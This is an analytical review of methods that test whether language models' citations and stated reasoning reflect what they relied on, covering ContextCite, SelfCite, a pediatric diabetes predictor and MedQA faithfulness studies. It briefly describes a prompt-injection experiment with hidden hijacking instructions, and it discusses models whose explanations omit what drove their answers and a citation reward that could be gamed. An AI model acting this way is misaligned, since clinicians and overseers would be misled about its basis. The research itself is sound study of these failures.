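If a model's own citations are unreliable, software can work out from deletions what they should have been. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the sentences that caused a statement, even if the model misread them and they don't support it. The method works on a finished answer whether or not the model cited anything:

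1. Split the source text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the same answer from what is left.
4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. The weight on each sentence is its score.

Testing 98 sentences one by one would take at least 98 deletions. In one example, ContextCite needed only 32, because it assumes that only a few sentences matter and sets most of the weights to zero. The linear model predicts log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

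Random deletions also help when a note repeats a fact. If only sentences 2 and 3 of the warfarin note can be deleted, Model A's probability is 0.95 with both INR readings, 0.94 with either one, and 0.35 with neither. Deleting sentence 2 lowers the log-odds by 0.19 if sentence 3 is present and by 3.37 if sentence 3 is already missing, as it is in half of the random deletions that remove sentence 2. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each sentence the average of these two losses, a weight of about 1.8, so both readings get credit.

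The fit is imperfect because a linear model adds up separate effects and can't represent the rule that either reading is enough. In this example, it would predict a probability of 0.88 with one reading and 0.54 with neither, but the true values are 0.94 and 0.35. A clinician who saw the two weights would know that both readings mattered, but not that either one would have been enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat every alternative at predicting the effect of further deletions. The alternatives included attention weights and semantic similarity, the measure Parambath and colleagues' interface uses to choose which sentence to highlight. Because the evaluation also used deletions, the results share the weaknesses of deletion tests. They don't establish how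 well the method works on hospital notes, either.

In an experiment close to Model B's case, the researchers hid instructions in the source text meant to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. ContextCite should likewise give the pharmacist's advice a high score if Model B depends on that advice, even though Model B never cites it.

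ContextCite requires access to the language model's probabilities and dozens of extra runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the linear model ContextCite fits is specific to one example, so the runs have to be repeated for the next patient. ContextCite also measures the probability of the exact wording. If a deletion makes the language model write "hold the warfarin" instead of "withhold the warfarin", the probability of the original answer falls even though the decision is the same.

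### SelfCite: rewarding citations that matter to the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletions to teach a model to cite what it relied on, so that it would not need dozens of extra runs each time. For each statement in an answer, they score a set of citations as follows:

reward = log p(statement | cited text only) − log p(statement | text without the citations)

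This is the sum of two measures that closely resemble ERASER's but use logarithms. "Probability drop" corresponds to comprehensiveness, and "probability hold" to sufficiency with the subtraction reversed, so that a higher value is better. The probability with the full text appears in both measures and cancels out in the sum.

With the invented warfarin figures, the reward for Model A's citations is ln(0.93 ÷ 0.30) = 1.13, and the reward for Model B's is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.93) = −0.84. If Model B cited sentence 5 instead, and that sentence alone gave a probability of 0.92, its reward would be ln(0.92 ÷ 0.40) = 0.83. Model B would therefore get a higher reward for citing the pharmacist, the source of its advice.

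Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, which others had already trained to cite sentences. They used it to generate ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. They trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones. The statements stayed the same in each pair, so the training targeted what the model cites rather than how it reaches an answer. A version of Model B trained this way might still copy the pharmacist, but a clinician would be able to see this from its citations.

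On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long-document tasks, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the researchers chose the best of the ten citation sets, and to 79.1 when they also trained the model first. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences justified each statement, so this F1 measures support. The improvement suggests that on these tasks, the sentences a model relies on usually support what it writes, but it doesn't show how much more often the citations matched what the model had used.

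The same scoring puts ContextCite, which scored 68.9 with 256 deletions, at a disadvantage. It loses points whenever it correctly identifies a sentence that the model misread, because that sentence doesn't support the statement.

The researchers also had to stop the model from earning rewards by citing more text. They rejected most sets of citations longer than 384 tokens. When the original citations were shorter than the preferred set, they added random nearby sentences to the originals before training, so that the model would not learn to prefer longer citations. With this step, F1 on one of the tasks rose from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens.

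## Cedar: a diabetes risk predictor tested for both agreement and reliance

ContextCite and SelfCite were built and tested on general documents. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, ran deletion tests on real patient records. Their system, Cedar, predicts outcomes for young people with diabetes and lists the record values behind each prediction. They also asked two specialists to read Cedar's explanations, so the study has results for both reliance and clinicians' agreement.

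### A table of values instead of quotations

The records come from Texas Children's Hospital. They cover 4,018 patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and 2,489 with type 2, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Cedar reads the records from the first 18 months after diagnosis, divided into three six-month visits, and predicts the patient's state at 24 months.

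For type 2 diabetes, Cedar predicts seven yes-or-no outcomes. Three are complications: high blood pressure, dyslipidemia (unhealthy levels of fat in the blood) and microalbuminuria (small amounts of protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage). The other four are treatment goals, such as an HbA1c below 7%. The HbA1c blood test reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. For type 1, Cedar predicts the three complications and the HbA1c goal.

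A type 2 record has 47 features, including test results, medications, age and social circumstances such as food insecurity. The researchers removed the measurements that define each outcome, so Cedar can't see HbA1c when it predicts the HbA1c goal. Cedar runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and works in four steps:

1. Software adds two or three sentences of general medical guidance to the prompt.
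2. The model gives a probability, then a table of cited values, then its reasoning in prose.
3. A program checks each cited value against the record and deletes any that don't match. Another call to the model reviews the citations and may revise the probability.
4. The model answers the prompt from step 2 three more times. Cedar averages those three probabilities, then averages the result with the probability from step 3.

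Each row of the table lists a feature, a visit, a value, a direction and an importance. A hypothetical row might list a BMI z-score (a child's body mass index compared with others of the same age and sex) of 2.4 at 18 months, marked as increasing risk and having high importance. The tests for cited sentences also apply to cited values. Deletion is easier with values, because hiding one doesn't leave broken text.

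The model writes its probability before the table so that the probability isn't lost if a long answer is cut off. The table can therefore affect the final score only through the review in step 3.

Palacios and colleagues measure accuracy with ROC-AUC (called AUC in the EviGen results), the chance that a patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Cedar averaged 0.815 for type 2 diabetes, compared with 0.700 and 0.656 for two groups of conventional machine-learning models trained on the same hospital's data. For type 1, Cedar averaged 0.756, compared with 0.631 and 0.603. The evidence that Cedar is more accurate is weaker for single outcomes, because its confidence interval overlapped with that of the best conventional model for every outcome except dyslipidemia.

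This accuracy does not come from the citations. A single request to the same Claude model, without Cedar's checks and repeated answers, reached about 0.81 for type 2 diabetes and was wrong about almost the same patients. The extra steps clearly improved accuracy only with Llama 3.3, the weakest of the four models the researchers tried.

### Checking the values against the chart

Cedar cited 70,246 values across 2,490 predictions. Four of those values, all in type 2 records, did not match the record. EviGen's language models misquoted far more often, but they had to copy prose from long notes, while Cedar copies numbers from a labeled table.

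A cited value counts as a match if it is within 0.5 or 5% of the true value, whichever is larger. An HbA1c of 6.8% cited as 7.2% would match, although the two values are on opposite sides of the 7% goal. A creatinine of 0.6 cited as 1.0 would also match. Such mistakes are probably rare, since the model only has to copy a number, but the count of four doesn't rule them out.

The check also compares each citation with the table Cedar reads, which does not always contain the original chart data. GPT-5.1 extracted the social circumstances from social workers' notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the results. Clinical experts reviewed about ten patients per factor to improve the prompts but did not record an error rate. If GPT-5.1 misread a note about food insecurity and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the error, Cedar could cite the wrong answer and still pass the check.

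Correct copying can also carry an error forward. In a separate review of 82 type 2 predictions, four used physiologically impossible levels of C-peptide, a marker of the body's own insulin production. Palacios and colleagues describe the matching test as a check on transcription, not on clinical judgment.

### Hiding the cited values

For the deletion tests, the researchers sampled up to ten patients per outcome, which gave 70 type 2 records with 2,050 citations and 40 type 1 records with 1,046. They hid values from each record and reran step 2, so the results describe the model's first probability, before the review and averaging that produce Cedar's final score. The model always output its most likely word in this step, so chance should account for little of the change in probability.

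| Measure | How the researchers computed it | Type 2 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 minus the change in probability when the model sees only the cited values | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | Share of cited values that move the probability by at least 0.10 when hidden one at a time | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The names come from ERASER, but both definitions differ from the originals. Higher sufficiency is better here, and 0.95 means the probability changed by 0.05 on average when the model was given only what it had cited.

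The change to comprehensiveness matters more. ERASER deletes all the cited text at once and reports how far the probability falls. Cedar computes its version per citation, so 0.08 means that about 8% of citations, or roughly two of the 29 in an average type 2 record, moved the probability by ten points or more on their own, not that the probability fell by 0.08. That share is a little higher than the paper's conclusion that "no single citation is decisive" would suggest.

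A low score on this version is also weak evidence against reliance. Model A, which based its warfarin advice on two high INR readings, had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 under ERASER's definition. Hiding either reading alone lowers its probability by only 0.01, so neither would count under Cedar's definition. At most one of its three citations would count, giving a score of 0.33.

Palacios and colleagues changed the definition because Cedar cites so much of the record. They write that deleting all the citations at once "would remove most of the input and measure little". This is a reasonable objection to ERASER's test, but it also weakens the sufficiency result. If the citations make up most of the input, a model given only the citations still has most of the record, so its probability would be unlikely to move far whatever it had relied on.

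The feature list allows a rough estimate of the cited share of a record. A complete type 2 record has 97 values if age, sex, social circumstances and other fixed characteristics count once and everything else counts at each of three visits. Twenty-nine citations would be 30% of that. Real records have gaps because doctors don't order every test at every visit. Total cholesterol, for instance, was missing for 70% of type 2 patients at diagnosis. The cited share of the values present must therefore be higher, and the researchers describe it as more than half.

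Hiding ten random values moved the probability by 0.065, equivalent to a sufficiency of 0.935. Hiding the ten citations that the model ranked highest moved it by 0.32, equivalent to 0.68. The sufficiency score of 0.95 is good, but only slightly better than the score for losing ten values at random. The missing comparison would show the model only 29 random values. If that also scored about 0.9, the choice of citations would explain little of the high sufficiency.

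### Ten random values as a control

The strongest evidence that Cedar relies on its citations comes from hiding them in groups. The researchers ranked each record's citations by the importance the model had given them, then hid the top one, three, five and ten together. For comparison, they hid the same number of values chosen at random, repeating the draw 20 times for each patient. These are the average changes in probability for type 2, in either direction:

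| Values hidden | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked citation | 0.11 |
| Ten highest-ranked citations | 0.32 |
| Ten random values | 0.065 |

A change of 0.32 could take a patient's risk from 65% to 33%, and it is about five times the change from hiding random values. For type 1, hiding ten random values changed the probability by about 0.06, again far less than hiding the top ten citations.

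Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared each explanation from seven language models on four tasks with random selections of the same size. In nearly a third of the English tests that used deletion, the explanation did worse than the random selections, a problem that would have gone unnoticed without this control.

Basu and Chakraborty also found that the method of removal affects the result. Replacing text with retrieved text instead of deleting it changed whether an explanation passed their threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons. Palacios and colleagues used only one method, hiding values. Replacing a high blood sugar reading with a normal one might produce a different gap, because a model may treat a missing test differently from a normal result.

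Cedar's control drew its ten random values from all those available in the record, including values that Cedar had cited. If more than half of a record is cited, then on average more than half of the random ten are cited too. The test therefore compares the highest-ranked citations with a mixture of cited and uncited values. This is good evidence that the model's importance ratings identify values that affect its output, but it doesn't show whether cited values matter more than uncited ones. Testing that would require drawing the random ten from uncited values alone.

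The sufficiency test partly answers that question. Hiding every uncited value changed the predicted probability by 0.05, less than half the effect of hiding the highest-ranked citation. Cedar's top citations clearly influence its predictions, whereas TrialGPT's sentence scores and EviGen's quotation checks could not establish whether the cited evidence influenced those systems' outputs.

### Many clues or one recent fact

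Palacios and colleagues conclude that Cedar's predictions rest on "the combined weight of many mutually supporting clues", much as a clinician reasons. Their evidence is that hiding most citations individually has little effect, but the effect grows as more are hidden together. The same pattern would appear if a record contained one important fact in several forms, or if the model could switch to other values when its usual ones were hidden.

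Some citations appear to affect the prediction much more than others. Hiding the median citation changed the predicted probability by about 0.01, while hiding the highest-ranked one changed it by 0.11 on average, a third of the effect of hiding the top ten.

The researchers' own review of Cedar's errors shows what that citation usually is. They examined 82 type 2 predictions, of which 42 were right and 40 wrong. In 70 of them, Cedar cited the patient's earlier state on the very outcome it was predicting, for example that a patient already had dyslipidemia. This citation typically ranked first. In 64 of the 70, Cedar predicted that the patient's last recorded state would continue:

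| Patient's state from 18 to 24 months | Patients | Cedar predicted no change |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Changed | 29 | 28 (97%) |

Cedar predicted no change about as often for patients who were about to change as for other patients. The difference between the two rates, 88% and 97%, could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe Cedar as "to first order, a last-observation-carried-forward classifier", meaning it mostly repeats the latest known answer. This is hard to reconcile with their account of many clues acting together, at least for the yes-or-no prediction.

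The 82 cases somewhat overstate how often Cedar repeats the last state, because the researchers chose about as many errors as correct predictions. Across a larger group of test patients, Cedar repeated the last state about 78% of the time. When the researchers added to the prompt how often such states persist, the figure rose to 95%. With the revised prompt, Cedar correctly predicted 31 of 277 changes, down from 51.

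The other values do contribute something. For type 2, Cedar had an average ROC-AUC of 0.813 in this analysis, compared with 0.761 for a simple rule that repeats the last known state. The rule gives everyone in the same state the same score, whereas Cedar can rank one patient with dyslipidemia above another. But the rule's yes-or-no predictions correlated better with the results than Cedar's did on five of the seven outcomes, partly because Cedar's probabilities were too high for uncommon complications.

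In another experiment, the researchers divided each record in two. One part was the outcome's own history, meaning the test results and diagnosis codes that define it. The other was everything else, including medications, other tests and social circumstances. They gave each part to the same Claude model, with these average results over 1,600 type 2 predictions:

| What the model used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
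| Outcome's own history | 0.79 |
| Everything else | 0.67 |
| Cedar's usual input | 0.81 |

Cedar scored 0.31 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the history alone accounted for 0.29 of that gain. Adding everything else to a complete history changed the scores for individual outcomes by −0.005 to +0.018.

Palacios and colleagues point out that the comparison with Cedar is uneven because the two models had different inputs. The model given only the history had the defining measurements, such as HbA1c, that they withheld from Cedar. Cedar had medical guidance and information on some medications that the other model lacked. The experiment also shows where the useful information is in the record, but not what Cedar used. A model could ignore the history and reach a similar score in some other way.

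That other route seems to exist. The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the history missing, using 100 patients per outcome. One outcome was whether patients would reach the HbA1c goal on metformin alone, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes:

| History available | History alone | History and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Latest visit only | 0.851 | 0.849 |

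The rest of the record helped a lot when the history was old but not at all when it was recent. The latest results apparently already contain much of the information that the other values provide about the outcome. If so, hiding one cited value may have little effect because another value, cited or not, carries the same information. The samples are small and the researchers made about 150 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, but the pattern was similar across outcomes. In all 11 cases where the history alone scored below the rest of the record, using both scored higher than using the history alone.

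The results fit a simpler account than the paper's, in which the patient's recent state usually determines the yes-or-no prediction, and the other values adjust the probability or substitute for that state when it is missing. A direct test would be to hide the patient's earlier states on the outcome, along with close substitutes for them, and then hide an equal number of other highly ranked citations. If many independent clues matter, the second change should also move Cedar's probability substantially.

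### What the two endocrinologists' agreement measures

Two pediatric endocrinologists (specialists in childhood diabetes and other hormone disorders) who co-wrote the paper reviewed 63 of Cedar's type 2 predictions. They saw the citation table and the prose reasoning, but not the probability, the full record or what happened to the patient. For each case, they named the prediction the explanation supported and rated its clinical usefulness from 1 to 5.

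One endocrinologist agreed with Cedar's prediction in 92.1% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.84) and the other in 88.9% (kappa 0.78). The two agreed with each other in 90.5%. They were not asked which values they would have cited, so these figures measure agreement only on the prediction and are not comparable with TrialGPT's citation F1.

The task was to read an argument and infer its conclusion. High agreement shows that Cedar's explanations are readable and point clearly to one conclusion. They would be just as clear if the conclusion were wrong or the model had reached it in some other way. A clinician who read Model B's three citations about warfarin and INR would also conclude that the patient should skip tonight's dose.

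Researchers call a model simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that an observer may succeed only because the explanation gives the answer away. To correct for this, it groups explanations by whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Within each group, it measures how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions over a baseline made from the input alone. Cedar's review had no such baseline because the endocrinologists never made predictions from the record.

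Cedar's tables probably reveal its predictions even to someone with no medical training, who could often guess them by counting the rows marked as increasing risk. In the 82-case error review, the share of citations with that label correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with Cedar's probability for the three complications. The labels are more confusing for treatment goals, where "increasing risk" refers to harm and therefore means evidence against reaching the goal. Palacios and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with "supports outcome" and "opposes outcome".

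The review included 31 predictions that were wrong. On 29 of them, at least one endocrinologist reached the same wrong conclusion, and on 24 both did. The published totals also make it possible to work out the figures for the 32 correct predictions:

| Endocrinologists who reached Cedar's prediction | Cedar right | Cedar wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 24 |
| One | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

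When both endocrinologists made the same prediction as Cedar, it was wrong in 24 of 54 cases (44%). The error rate for the whole set, in which the researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions, was only slightly higher at 49%. The two endocrinologists' usefulness ratings averaged 4.68 and 3.95 and were no lower for wrong predictions.

Disagreement was more informative, since Cedar was wrong in seven of the nine cases where at least one endocrinologist disagreed with it. Palacios and colleagues write that Cedar's errors "cannot be detected from its rationale". This is slightly too strong, although nine cases are few and most of the errors went unnoticed. Another warning sign was that the directions marked in the explanations sometimes contradicted Cedar's own probability. In the error review, this happened in 25% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones.

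The endocrinologists might have made many of the shared errors even with the whole chart, so those errors don't necessarily mean that Cedar's explanations misled them. In the separate error review, the last state was known for 33 errors, and in 28 of them the patient's state then changed. Little in the records seems to predict such changes. When the researchers trained another model specifically to predict them, giving it the full record instead of the last state alone improved its average ROC-AUC by only 0.03.

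The review can't separate these explanations because the endocrinologists saw only what Cedar had selected. According to one figure caption, though, Cedar errs where "two clinicians reading the same record also fail". The main text is more careful, stating that the result doesn't show how clinicians would have done with the full record. Palacios and colleagues propose a larger study in which clinicians make predictions from the full record, with and without Cedar's explanation. If clinicians made more errors with the explanation than without it on the cases Cedar got wrong, the explanation would be misleading them. If they made the same errors either way, the record probably didn't contain the answer.

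## Medical exam cases: removing the facts a model says it used

Other researchers have run similar tests on medical exam questions, which are easier to obtain than hospital records. They all took questions from MedQA, a public collection based on medical licensing exams. A typical question describes an invented patient in a paragraph called a vignette, then asks for a diagnosis or the next step and offers several options.

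These results apply only partly to record citations. A vignette is far shorter and tidier than a patient's record. The studies also test reasons that a model gives in its own words, such as "cardiac anomalies", whereas a record citation points to a particular sentence or value. The exam questions are public, so a model may also have memorized an answer during training.

### Deleting each stated reason

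Bolla and colleagues gave 150 MedQA questions to six models. Each model explained its reasoning, listed the clinical concepts behind its answer (five in the deletion test) and chose an option. For each concept, the researchers removed its mentions from the question and asked the model again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as one the model had used.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The researchers conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are all poor signs that a model's stated reasons drove its answer. They rely on three results:

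- Deletions changed the answer at a rate of 0.212 when the original answer was correct and 0.398 when it was incorrect.
- The more consistently a model answered a repeated question, the less often deletions changed its answer (a correlation of −0.466).
- Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

The conclusion is right in principle. Model B, which copied the pharmacist's advice about warfarin, would be accurate and consistent and would agree with Model A. But the experiment is weak evidence for the conclusion because of how the researchers decided which concepts a model had used.

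### How often the answer changes anyway

The study has no control in which the researchers delete uncited text. Cedar's researchers ran a similar control by hiding random values. The study also doesn't describe repeating the question after each deletion to separate a real effect from chance.

Two other experiments in the same paper give an idea of how much this matters. In one, the researchers asked each unedited question ten times, with the model choosing its words partly at random. In the other, GPT-4o mini reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. These are the shares of answers that changed, in percent, with the last column showing how often a repeated run departed from the model's usual answer:

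| Model | Cited concept deleted | Question reworded | Same question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 16 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28 | 30 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33 | 14 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28 | 51 | 27 |

The first column averages 25%, slightly more than the paper's overall figure of 23.3%, and the second averages about 22%. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a reason the model had given. Deletion had a clearer effect on the other three models, especially DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma.

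Rewording is an imperfect control because it alters the whole question, and GPT-4o mini may have dropped some details. The last column, which averages 12%, is a better guide to chance. If the deletion test used the same random setting, chance alone could account for about half of the changes. But overlapping clues in a vignette can hide a concept's effect, as the two INR readings did in the warfarin note. The true share of concepts that mattered could therefore be lower or higher than 23.3%.

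### A deleted diagnosis that the question may not contain

The paper's worked example raises a further doubt. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, because it thought the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause heart defects and a cleft palate. It cited five concepts:

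| Concept | In the case as printed? | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes, the jaw and palate | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as an answer option | Changed |

The paper counts three of the five as causal, for a score of 0.60. But the model inferred the diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome. The paper prints only a shortened case, and unless the full question names the syndrome, there was nothing to delete. In that case, either the researchers removed something else or the model gave a different answer to the same text. The second explanation is plausible because one of the three rewordings of this question also changed the model's answer.

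Hypoparathyroidism means low parathyroid hormone, the option the model chose. Removing that option would force a different answer whatever the model had relied on. Of the three concepts that describe the patient, only one changed the answer when removed. The paper doesn't report how many of the other cited concepts were inferences like these.

### Secure answers are harder to overturn

Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A simpler explanation for the gap between correct and incorrect answers is that models are surer of the correct ones. Suppose that deleting a fact lowers the probability of the chosen answer by 20 percentage points. A drop from 95% to 75% leaves the answer unchanged, but after a drop from 45% to 25%, another option will probably overtake it. The fact mattered in both cases, but the test only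 counts it when the answer changes.

The other results fit this explanation. Deletions changed MiniMax's answer 3.5% of the time on questions that most models got right and 38.2% on those that most got wrong. MedGemma's rate was 90% on the questions it answered least consistently. A model that often gives different answers to an unedited question will also give different answers after a deletion, so some of the correlation between consistency and the deletion score would appear even if deletions had no effect.

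The small overlap in stated reasons is also hard to interpret, because models describe the same thing in different words. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, about as little as lists from two different models. The paper doesn't mention matching synonyms, so "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" may have counted as different concepts. Even two lists of five that share one concept overlap by only 11%, since they contain nine different concepts between them.

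GPT-4o mini and OpenBioLLM date from 2024. MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash are much newer, but none of the six models is among the strongest now available.

### Rewriting the case instead of cutting words out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a more careful method on 30 MedQA questions. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in a question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results.
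2. For each fact, GPT-4o rewrites the question so that a reader can no longer tell what the fact was.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers estimate how far removing each fact shifted the answers, using data from similar facts in other questions to reduce noise.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each fact influenced the answer.

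In one question, a man's sleep study records 12 pauses in breathing and 30 episodes of shallow breathing over seven hours. These 42 episodes average six an hour, which fits the answer option that he has more than five an hour. The rewritten question mentions the sleep study but leaves out its results, so a model that did this calculation should become less sure of that option.

The researchers measure the shift in answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. This helps with the problem of secure answers because the divergence can reveal an effect even when the most common answer stays the same. If a model chose one of two options 95% of the time before the edit and 75% afterwards, the divergence would be about 0.23.

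The faithfulness score is the correlation between each fact's effect on the answers and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The method also tests facts that the model doesn't mention, so it can detect when one of them influenced the answer, as the pharmacist's advice did in Model B's case.

| Model | Faithfulness on MedQA | 90% credible interval |
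|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The oldest model scored highest, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. All three scores are positive, so the explanations probably give a little information about what influenced the models.

One question shows how an explanation can mislead. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, seems anorexic, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

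| Fact removed | Effect on answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| She was alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| She refused further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

Claude never cited the fact with the largest effect. A clinician checking its reasoning would have looked at the vital signs, which had much less effect. Claude's score on this question was −0.27, but the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22, so the direction is uncertain.

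The rewrites also contain mistakes. GPT-4o once removed a patient's body mass index when it should have removed only the vital signs. In another case, it deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near the ovary but left in the question about which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. Matton and colleagues consider the rewrites good overall and treat such mistakes as exceptions. All three models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

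### Edits to the question and to the reasoning

The largest of these studies, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on MedQA and three other medical question sets, producing about 364,000 answers. It used 17 kinds of edit to the chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and 13 kinds of edit to the question.

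Some edits to the question are "destructive", meaning they change clinical information. For example, "reports fever" becomes "does not report fever", "mild" becomes "severe", or the patient's age or sex changes. Others are "preserving", such as adding that the patient's cousin recently travelled abroad.

For 10,615 destructive edits to findings, severity, age or sex, the researchers checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

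| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main result is the 72.9%, which the paper calls the chain-decoupling rate. In one example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama 3.1 still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer.

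A clinical review of the edits makes this figure harder to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, about a quarter of which had only an irrelevant sentence added. They never both judged that the right answer had clearly changed. The paper reports that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of cases, but this includes questions that one or both clinicians found ambiguous. They agreed that the right answer had not changed at all in 60.4%.

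Keeping the original answer was therefore usually reasonable, so the criticism of the models depends on their failure to mention the edit in their reasoning. But a faithful explanation can leave out an age that makes no difference to the treatment. Xu and colleagues argue that it should still mention such a change, which is a stricter standard than naming the facts that drove the answer. Some edits also made poor medical sense, since their rules can turn a 40-year-old into a five-year-old without changing the rest of the case. The two clinicians judged 5.6% and 26.9% of the edited questions invalid.

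### Irrelevant sentences that change the answer

The rates for each type of edit are more informative. These are averages for the nine open models that had no special training in reasoning:

| Edit to the question | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Delete a random sentence | 44% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 29% |
| Negate a finding | 21% |
| Change the patient's age or sex | 17% |
| Reverse the severity | 15% |

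Adding a line about the patient's coffee intake or dental cleaning changed the answer more often than reversing a clinical finding. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the models always chose the most likely next word. But the comparison is rough, because only about a tenth of the questions contained a phrase the researchers could negate.

Bolla and colleagues also tested OpenBioLLM-8B, but they didn't include random deletions as a control. In their study, deleting a reason the model had cited changed 28% of its answers, while in the other study, deleting a random sentence changed 49%. This comparison suggests that the 28% is weak evidence that the model relied on its stated reasons. It doesn't prove that those reasons were irrelevant, because the two studies used different questions and a whole sentence contains more than one concept.

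The two clinicians assessed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one, after the patient's age or sex was edited, the model gave a non-urgent answer despite signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning itself, for example by deleting a step or cutting it off halfway, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and their median accuracy was 0.4 points higher that way. The researchers conclude that the visible reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer.

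However, accuracy can stay level even when many answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers and 11% of Gemma-2-9B's, yet Mistral-7B's average accuracy across the main edits to the reasoning rose by 1.7 points. The reasoning therefore seems to have had some influence, at least in some models. The model also still had the question after each edit, so even if it had used its reasoning, it could have worked out the same answer again.

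The researchers distinguish "decorative" reasoning from "unfaithful" reasoning. Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer might still correctly describe how the model reached it, or help a clinician check the answer.

The researchers calculated the chain-decoupling rate for only 11 open models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters and mostly date from 2023 or 2024. These include versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, several models trained on medical text, and two trained for reasoning. The researchers also tested three larger commercial models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but could not calculate the rate for them because they had saved only the models' answers.

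### Evidence that a model should reject

The concern in the exam studies is that a model's answer depends too little on the facts it cites. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in questions about clinical trials. Each of its 203 questions asked how a treatment compares with an alternative and came with the reports of the relevant trials. GPT-5 mini replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance.

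One question was about trials of starting HIV treatment on the day of diagnosis. The altered version replaced the treatment with a "ladder". Llama 3.1 answered that the ladder increased the number of patients taking HIV drugs, and cited two trials as evidence.

When they had the trial reports, most models usually gave the same answers for the altered treatments as for the real ones. Even when the prompt told the models to be skeptical, altering the treatments raised no model's share of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points on average. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong.

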